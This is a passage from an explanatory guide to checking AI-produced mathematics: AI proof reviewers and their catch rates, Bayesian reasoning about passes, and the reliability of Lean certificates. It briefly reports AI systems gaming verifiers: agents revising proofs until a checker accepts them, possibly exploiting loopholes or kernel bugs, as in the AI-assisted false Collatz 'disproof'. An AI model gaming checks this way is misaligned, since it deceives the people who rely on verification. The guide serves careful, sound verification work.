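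OSVerify splits the job between two agents. The first, the proposer, looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, with the full text always in view. The second, the validator, receives one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. It judges each proposed error 16 times, and the proof's score depends only on the worst one:

score = largest share of "substantial" votes for any proposed error

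Suppose the proposer suggests four errors, and the validator calls them substantial in 0, 2, 3 and 15 of its 16 runs. The score is 15/16, so OSVerify rejects the proof unless the user has set a higher threshold.

Nie and colleagues designed it this way because confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one. In their test on First Proof solutions, the same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. The comparison is slightly imprecise because another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were real.

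### Catch rates

Nie and colleagues tested the three designs on proofs whose validity was already known:

- Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, and 58 invalid solutions written by AI models.
- Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid AI solutions to competition problems.
- FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions, by people and AI systems, to the 20 research problems in First Proof's first two rounds.

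They deliberately used weak models as reviewers, to imitate a reviewer facing problems it can't reliably solve. With one of these, gpt-oss-120b, the catch rates at a false-alarm rate of at most 5% were as follows:

| Reviewer | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
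| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge's scores are zero because it rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass everything. With a limit of 10%, it did catch 43.3% of the invalid First Proof solutions. For the last row, Nie and colleagues trained the validator on about 1,700 proposed errors from other competition problems.

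The researchers chose the threshold for each vote using the same proofs they used to measure the catch rate, which could inflate the results. They ran a fairer check on Putnam100, setting the threshold with 100 other valid solutions. In that check, OSVerify without the trained validator caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting caught none of the invalid solutions.

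The 89.6% on Putnam100 probably overstates performance in other uses. All the valid solutions were official and all the invalid ones came from AI models, so a reviewer could do well partly by recognizing the style. GPT-5.5 also selected the invalid solutions by comparing them with the official ones, and experts then confirmed its choices, so the collection leaves out any mistakes GPT-5.5 missed. Training the validator raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points on Putnam100 but by only 4 on FirstProof-Eval.

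Experts originally marked 42 solutions in Hard2Verify as valid, but Nie and colleagues found that five of them were not. One of the five relied on the false claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically.

### What a pass is worth

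With a 5% false-alarm rate, the catch rates from these tests change a reader's confidence as follows:

| Catch rate | Pass, starting at 50% | Pass, starting at 70% | Pass, starting at 90% | Rejection, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.9% (vote, First Proof) | 60% | 78% | 93% | 12% |
| 58.0% (OSVerify, First Proof) | 69% | 84% | 95% | 8% |
| 62.3% (trained validator, First Proof) | 72% | 85% | 96% | 7% |
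| 89.6% (trained validator, Putnam) | 90% | 96% | 99% | 5% |

A pass from reviewers like these is useful but modest evidence that a research result is correct, because even the best of them on First Proof would pass more than a third of the wrong proofs. A stronger model would probably do better, but these tests don't show by how much.

The value of a pass depends almost entirely on the catch rate, the share of flawed proofs the reviewer rejects. Reducing false alarms would barely help. If the trained validator never rejected a correct proof, a pass would raise the probability that a proof is correct from 50% to 73%, instead of to 72%.

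The false-alarm rate matters much more after a rejection, and the tests measured it imprecisely. With only 35 valid First Proof solutions, a 5% limit allows at most one false alarm, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14.5%. If the true rate were 14.5%, a rejected proof that had a 50% chance of being correct before review would have a 19% chance of being correct instead of 7%.

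A rejection also shouldn't settle the matter for a result that was likely to be correct before the review. If a reader begins with 90% confidence and the trained validator rejects the proof, that confidence falls to 42%. A rejection from OSVerify comes with a specific objection, which a specialist can often check quickly. The problem it identifies may be real but repairable, as the problems in the eleven OpenAI preprints were.

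### Twelve clean reviews and one error

One pass is modest evidence, and a recent number theory paper shows why collecting a dozen may not make it stronger. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proved a conjecture that had been open for more than 50 years. The Manin constant is the factor by which two standard differentials attached to an elliptic curve differ. According to the conjecture, this factor is always 1 or −1 for one particular curve in each family.

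AI systems helped find the proof, and AI systems also reviewed an early draft twelve times. According to Liu, the reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (Nie and colleagues list slightly different models.) Neither the AI reviewers nor the human authors found an error. OSVerify then found a mistake and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. It was running GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so it probably succeeded because of how it searched, not because it used a stronger model.

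Suppose each round of review catches 36% of wrong drafts and never rejects a correct one. If the rounds missed errors independently, a wrong draft would have about a 0.5% chance (0.64^12) of passing twelve rounds. A reader who started with even odds that a draft was correct would be 99.5% confident in it after it passed all twelve.

Now suppose that half of all wrong drafts contain only errors that these reviewers never notice, and that each round catches 72% of the others. The average catch rate is still 36%, but half of the wrong drafts will pass any number of rounds. Confidence then rises much more slowly:

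| Reviews passed | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 71% | 65% |
| 12 | 99.5% | 67% |

If the reviewers share a blind spot, the second review adds a little and the next ten add almost nothing. Liu calls the twelve rounds independent, and the reviewers may well have worked separately. But they can still overlook the same thing, for example because they were trained on similar text or all read the paper in the same way.

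Nie and colleagues' voting test fits the second picture much better. Increasing the vote from 16 runs to 64 left the catch rate at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval and lowered it from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100. (These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from a single set of runs.) More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a particular proof, but they don't help if the model rejects some wrong proofs less often than some correct ones.

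Something similar happened with a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented in 2022, which says that two ways of building a basis in representation theory give the same result. According to Liu, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof for Q. Tang's manuscript and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. A repaired proof needs a new review because the changed parts are new.

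These two cases show that repeated reviews can miss serious errors, but not how often OSVerify misses them. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and is also an author of the Manin paper, and developers naturally describe the cases in which their tool succeeded. (The Nie who worked on the Manin paper is Ping Nie, not Fan Nie, the first author of the OSVerify paper.)

### Errors in real papers

The *K2-Horizon* report introduced MathErrataBench, which provides a larger test of shared blind spots. It contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, most of them based on corrections the authors made in later versions. For example, one theorem claims that an error shrinks like the fourth power of the step size, when it shrinks like the third. Eleven models each read every paper once and listed the problems they found.

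GPT-6 Astra found the most issues, 77.4%. The next three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each found between 52% and 54%. Astra also found 45 of the 47 issues graded as serious (95% interval 86% to 99%). An issue was serious if it could not be repaired, or if a full repair would need an essentially new proof or a major loss in what the paper claims, which is close to the definition of a fatal error.

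This is encouraging, but we can't use 96% as the catch rate when a reviewer finds no problems. The benchmark doesn't penalize false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. At that rate, it would hardly ever give a clean report. Fewer than three of the 15 matched a known issue. Some of the rest may be real problems that the authors never corrected, but a reader would have to check them all to find out.

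Astra found an issue and described it fully correctly, including its severity, only 42% of the time, so its severity labels are not a reliable guide to which objections matter most. A user could instead ask it to explain how each objection affects the main theorem, then start by checking those that would break the proof.

The eleven models also missed many of the same issues: all eleven missed 72 of the 717. If each model had missed issues independently at its own rate, the chance of all eleven missing a given issue would have been about 0.08%, and the expected number of such issues would have been less than one. Of the 72, 57 were minor and only one was serious, so using several different models seems to work well for catching serious errors in this kind of paper.

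On average, the models found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed more than the paper had shown. The one serious issue that every model missed was an overstatement of this kind. A reader who relies on a paper's introduction should therefore compare it with the theorem, even if an AI reviewer has found nothing wrong.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a similar test from a few months earlier, on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, each of the two AI reviewers missed about 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error.

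Both tests include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. AI reviewers may do worse on errors that authors find hard to see.

### Grading without a model solution

A grader of olympiad proofs usually has a correct solution and a marking scheme, while someone checking a new theorem has neither. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured how much this matters. They created 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions by planting errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had experts and AI models mark them from 0 to 7.

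They measured agreement between two graders with a score called quadratic weighted kappa:

agreement = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the marks) / (sum expected if the same marks were paired at random)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Because it squares the differences, one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine disagreements of one point.

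Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. No AI model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' marks, even when given the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, no model got above 0.53. The 0.53 figure is more relevant to new mathematics, which has no reference solution.

Taking the most common mark from 16 runs helped only slightly, and it hardly corrected the models that were consistently too generous. Kimi K2.5 gave an average of 2.24 points too many in a single run and 2.15 in a vote of 16, even when given the reference solution.

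These numbers measure how well models give the right partial credit, which is a different task from spotting a fatal error, and they come from a small sample of 48 solutions to six problems. Ospanov and colleagues also give their most detailed results for four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, that are weaker than today's best.

### Reviewers that can decline

Giving fewer passes can also make each one more valuable. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each with a stated justification. AI judges examine the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

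On 100 graduate-level science questions, the solver's first answers were right 56% of the time. The system's certified answers were right 88% of the time, but it certified an answer in only 35% of attempts. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 49% to 95%, but the system certified an answer in only 21% of attempts, and the 95% is based on just 19 certified answers. On an easier set of mathematics problems, where the solver was right more than 90% of the time, certification raised accuracy by at most 5 percentage points and left 13% to 27% of attempts without a certified answer.

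The science result corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, roughly that of a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 46% false-alarm rate. OSVerify, by contrast, has to keep nearly all the correct proofs. A system that declines often may suit someone who has many candidate results and needs only a few reliable ones, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants to know whether a single result is right.

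A simple vote did almost as well. Gupta and colleagues ran the solver eight times, which used about as much output text as the full system, and kept the 35% of questions with the most agreement. On those questions, 83% of the answers were right. The difference from the full system, about 5 points, has a 95% interval from −8 to 19, so it could easily be due to chance.

The certified answers were also more reliable than the reasoning behind them. Other AI auditors, which saw the reasoning but not the answer key, accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified arguments, depending on how their verdicts were combined. In 25 of 105 cases, the answer was right but one auditor rejected the argument. Nobody checked whether the auditors were right. Two pairs of open-weight auditors agreed hardly more than expected by chance, but this measure is hard to interpret because each auditor accepted around 90%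 of the arguments.

The system's certificates were also less reliable when it had to add an assumption. It certified 54 answers as they stood, and 52 of them were right (96%). It certified another 51 only after recording an added assumption, such as a choice of units or a narrower reading of the question, and 40 of those were right (78%). A user should read any added assumption before relying on the certificate.

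When the system declines to issue a certificate, however, the user learns very little. In a separate run of 100 questions, 88 finished without a technical error, and in 52 of those the system failed to write the argument in the required form, so no judge saw it. Users should ask why a certificate is missing before they treat its absence as evidence against a result.

### When the author has already used the reviewer

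Many authors now run an AI review before they post a paper. This is good for the mathematics, but if the same AI later reports no errors, that is weaker evidence than it would have been for an unreviewed draft. For example, *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026), a paper in algebraic topology, describes how ChatGPT found a problem in the original proof of one theorem and suggested a repair, which the author rewrote and checked.

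Suppose that 100 authors have correct proofs and 100 have wrong ones, and that they all use a reviewer that catches 60% of wrong proofs and never flags a correct one. The reviewer passes the 100 correct proofs and 40 of the wrong ones, so 71% of the proofs that pass the first time are correct. The other 60 authors revise until their proofs pass. Half of them fix the proof, and half only change it enough that the reviewer no longer detects the error. All 200 authors then post their papers, of which 130 (65%) are correct.

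A reader who runs the same reviewer on these papers will see all 200 pass, so the reader's confidence should stay at 65%. The earlier reviews raised the share of correct papers from half to 65%, but the reader's starting estimate already includes that improvement.

The same goes for AI agents that revise a proof until their own verifier accepts it. Danus, another system that Liu describes, does this for each intermediate fact and again for the finished paper, and its verifier sometimes accepts false statements. OSVerify guided a search that settled three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, and then accepted the final proofs. Because the search had used OSVerify's verdicts throughout, that acceptance was little evidence that the proofs were correct. Human experts then checked and confirmed the proofs, which was much stronger evidence.

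Authors can report which systems reviewed their work, what those systems found, and whether the final version has had a fresh review. A reader can then choose a reviewer that played no part in writing or revising the proof, preferably one that uses a different model and searches for errors in a different way. The reader can test how well that reviewer handles this kind of mathematics by planting a few errors in a copy of the proof, in both easy and difficult steps, and checking how many it finds.

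## Reading a machine-checked proof certificate

An AI reviewer can overlook a false step in a proof, but Lean checks every step, using a small core program called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, a proof "checked in Lean" shows that the formal statement, with its terms as defined in the code, follows from Lean's axioms. Lean does not check whether those definitions are the usual ones or whether the formal statement is the theorem in the paper.

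Kevin Buzzard's November post on the Xena blog sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly an AI-generated one. In Buzzard's wording, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes, they are:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
2. "does the code compile?"
3. "does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

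Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, but the first needs someone who understands the mathematics. For many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had answered all four questions when Buzzard wrote the post, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

### Does the statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is 3 or more, two positive whole numbers raised to the power n never add up to another positive whole number raised to the power n. Buzzard shows how easily someone could get this wrong in Lean, by writing that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then

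a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Adding the condition that a, b and c are positive fixes it.

Someone would soon notice this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone wrote "there exist" instead of "for all", the statement would mean only that some numbers don't satisfy Fermat's equation. Lean would accept a proof that uses a = b = c = 1 and n = 3, since 1 + 1 is not 1.

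A statement is easiest to check when it uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts check carefully. According to Hales, Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. But research mathematics often needs terms that Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not including any proof.

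Another example is Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. They include all 26 sporadic groups, exceptional cases that fit no general pattern, most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

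That is better evidence than it sounds. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had left one off, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. The proof is much weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a list that accidentally included every finite group would make the theorem trivial.

Buzzard counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had supplied some Lean code with each of these papers without claiming that it covered the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations weren't finished in time.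 If all a reader knows is that one of these papers comes with Lean code, there is about a one in eight chance that the code doesn't cover the main result.

### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

A formal statement can match the written question exactly and still be the wrong one if the question has a mistake. This happened twice in the study of 100 conjectures by Khaitan and colleagues. The wording of conjecture L2 allowed a number a to be 0, in which case an equation meant to restrict the problem had no real effect. The wording of L30 left out a technical condition from the original problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a counterexample to each.

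A simpler version of the L2 mistake would be to ask for a proof that if ax = 0, then x = 0, without saying that a is not 0. Someone could answer with a = 0 and x = 5. Lean would accept this counterexample to the statement as written, but it wouldn't show whether the intended statement is true.

Both of the model's counterexamples have Lean certificates. Khaitan and colleagues agree that the counterexamples are correct for the questions as written, but don't count them as solutions because they don't answer what the original authors wanted to know. A proof system can't detect this sort of mistake, but an expert probably would, because the solution would look suspiciously easy.

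### Translating the code back into English

Back-translation lets a reader check whether a formal statement matches a written one without reading Lean. Khaitan and colleagues used it on all 13 of their Lean files. One model translated the formal statements literally into mathematical English, with instructions to keep any mistakes. Another model compared the result with the source and listed discrepancies, such as a missing hypothesis or "for all" in place of "there exists".

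This check caught two problems in an earlier draft. One statement lacked the rescaling between its coordinates and the surrounding cube, which would have made one of its hypotheses vacuous. Another was missing a clause. Khaitan and colleagues corrected both, and all 13 files then passed.

L2 and L30 seem to have been among the files that passed. If so, back-translation didn't fail, since the formal statements matched the questions as written. But their passing does mean that the comparison should be with the original source of a problem, not with a summary or the prompt given to the model.

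Back-translation can also hide a mistake. A literal translation of Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem begins "for all natural numbers", which would look correct to a reader who doesn't count 0 as a natural number. The translating model should therefore explain what each term means in the code. It should also work in a new session without the paper, so that it can't use the paper to infer the intended meaning. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how often their procedure misses a mismatch, so a pass is helpful but doesn't replace a reading by someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

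It also helps to ask for Lean proofs of a few small facts about the new definitions. For instance, if a theorem begins "for every surface with these five properties", someone should prove that a familiar surface has all five, because otherwise the theorem may not apply to any surface.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process all of its files and check the proofs in them. Anyone can compile a small project, but compiling a large one can be very difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales says took 11 days to generate. Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, which he managed only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500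 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. This was sensible because Lean is also a programming language, and code from an unknown source could in theory delete files.

### Does it prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The simplest loophole is the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. An author can also add an axiom, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and then "prove" it in one line.

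Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics uses three standard axioms: that equivalent statements are interchangeable, that equivalent objects can be treated as equal, and the axiom of choice. Any other entry needs an explanation.

This command doesn't reveal assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. Mathlib lacks some of the geometry that Khaitan and colleagues needed, so in several of their harder proofs they wrote the missing facts into the theorem as hypotheses. In those cases, Lean checked only that the conclusion follows if these facts hold. They label each hypothesis clearly, and the practice is respectable. But the list of axioms for such a theorem looks no different from the list for a complete proof, so a reader has to check the hypotheses as well.

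Code can also change the meaning of a familiar term somewhere in its thousands of files, so that a statement looks right but isn't. Lean's manual therefore distinguishes "honest" proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit the system. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible default, because an agent that keeps trying until its code compiles may find a loophole by accident.

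For such proofs, the manual recommends always using a program called Comparator. First, someone the reader trusts writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then checks whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement. According to the instructions on Lean's package site, the user also lists which axioms the proof may use and can have a second kernel check it. Nobody then has to search the submitted code for tricks, but someone still has to read the challenge file. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the "sorry" in a challenge file is deliberate, so it is no reason to doubt the proof.

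### Can the kernel be wrong?

The kernel could fail because the logic behind it is inconsistent or because the program contains a bug. The logic is the smaller worry. Lean uses type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid the paradox of the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Hales explains that trying to define such a set in type theory is a syntax error.

Hales also describes work by Benjamin Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate between ordinary set theory and this kind of type theory. Translating type theory into set theory requires extra axioms about very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who trusts that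 version of set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

Bugs are a more practical concern. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's code contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was wrong.

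Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check certain parts of one unusual kind of definition, and a proof could use an unchecked part to derive a contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. The bug was hard to trigger by accident because Lean's ordinary front end catches the faulty definition, so exploiting it took code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of that report.

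A week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the old version was still in use. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, but that users need the current version of both programs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

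Paulson (2026), the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed by independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote that he didn't know of a single case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare won't start either.

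Two days later, de Moura reported cases that weaken this objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught them all. Although these bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from false theorems someone had put forward, they show that the two programs don't usually fail in the same place. By contrast, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its author had copied that part of the design. As with AI reviewers, a second checker helps most if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

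Since October, Lean has included four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

That proof isn't an absolute guarantee. It assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official kernel, which checked it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as a kernel called con-ron. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. For a false theorem to get through now, several quite different programs would all have to accept it, so I would worry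 far more about the formal statement.

### The theorem, the paper and the announcement

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the formal theorem stated in Lean, the published theorem in the manuscript, and the advertised achievement in the announcement. A certificate covers only the formal theorem. People who know the field have to judge whether the published theorem is as new and important as the announcement suggests.

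OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations shows how the three can differ. In September 2026 it released a proof, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company said this resolves a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem by establishing "statement 'C'" in the official formulation. OpenAI also said that it didn't intend to claim the prize.

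Statement C allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this "a controversial loophole". Liu says the version with a force is expected to be much easier than the version without one, and is less interesting. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof in November concerned the version without a force. Neither criticism is an objection to the formal theorem, so a reader could be sure that OpenAI had proved exactly what it stated and still think the announcement overstated its importance.

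### A certified theorem with an uncertified proof

A different dispute concerns OpenAI's written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared that proof with the Lean code and found that parts don't match. They argue that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be correct, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

They illustrate this with a short example. Let

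p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more. The written "proof" factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorization is

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

which does prove the theorem, because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative here either. When Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factorization. Lean accepted the result, as it should have, but the written proof was as wrong as before.

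A machine-checked proof can differ from the proof in the paper whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it. The system starts from a faithful statement of the theorem and uses the written proof as a guide. If a written step is false, Lean rejects the code for it, and the system has to find another way to prove the theorem. Nothing in this process checks whether the final argument matches the one in the paper.

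In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues focus on two intermediate results. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation solved by dividing by numbers that can be very small. According to the paper, controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input F is enough to control m derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim.

The paper's figure seems to be right all the same. One can write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F means that the size of a wave shrinks at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation costs one power of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives costs m more, which leaves

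(1 + |k|)^−(m+4) × (1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)^m = (1 + |k|)^−3

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than necessary and gets a power of −4, so the mismatch is not a mistake.

The other example is a bound on an effect of pressure, numbered (10.19), that the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper's argument relies on a cited theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead. The certificate is therefore no evidence that the paper applied the theorem correctly.

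Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other, and they are right. GPT-6 Astra makes the comparison fairly easy to start. When they asked it about specific passages, it described each of these two mismatches in a little over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches by hand took much longer.

They also make the stronger claim that formalization "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. A system that follows a written proof will probably get stuck more often if the main idea is wrong than if it is right, so success is some evidence for the idea. I wouldn't give it much weight, though, because a strong model can repair many errors. OpenAI said that the formalization and its verification took 17 hours.

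They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. In a precise sense, the task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. But this result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that translating a typical paper is hopeless, just as the halting problem doesn't stop programmers from seeing that most of their programs will finish.

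How much the dispute matters depends on what a reader wants from the paper. If the formal statement is faithful, the main theorem is true even if the prose contains errors. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, or to learn the method, also needs the written argument to be right. They should look for the exact lemma in the Lean code and, if it isn't there, treat it like any other unformalized AI result.

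### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 and released the Lean code with only a short note. He wrote that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions". There was no paper to compare the code with, so the claim rested entirely on the certificate. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

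*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, reports that the proof satisfies all four of Buzzard's criteria.

The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained it and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It is that if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s = 1 or s = −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, which is correct here because the zeta function has well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and n = 0 gives the first. The function has no value at s = 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

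Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a file of raw logical steps with no runnable code. To confirm that the code proves Mathlib's statement, the community wrote a separate file containing only that statement and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche. Several kernels then accepted the exported proof, including the official one, con-leche, con-ron and others that outside developers wrote in different programming languages.

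*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes how Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The comparison was needed because someone could have altered a definition in the library. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes, both on powerful machines.

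Not every run ended in acceptance. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, which then passed with a higher limit. None of these programs had found a false step, so neither outcome is a rejection.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran on computers there. He searched all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, then compiled them. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file, and nanoda checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems that the results depend on and found no errors.

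On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the proof with the same theorem statements. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. By the next day Rubinstein had compiled it, compared the statements and run six kernels, and everything passed. The shorter version is a rewrite of the original proof, so it isn't independent evidence in the way a different proof would be, but it is small enough for many more people to check.

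Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the company that produced the proof. The verdicts still come from the kernels rather than Claude, and both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the checks. People with no connection to either of them have also compiled the proof and run nanoda.

A written proof of the theorem will take longer. Rubinstein has used Claude and other AI systems to prepare a 265-page guide for readers who want to study the argument. So far, the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

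## Combining the evidence and deciding how much checking is enough

A result may come with a measured track record, an AI review that found no errors, a few test cases and a colleague's opinion. Bayes' rule combines these into one estimate of how likely the result is to be correct, using a few lines of arithmetic. Most of the inputs are rough, so the estimate is rough too, but the arithmetic shows which inputs matter and which check to do next.

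### The procedure

1. Choose a comparison class: results from a similar system, on similar problems, that reached the reader in a similar way.
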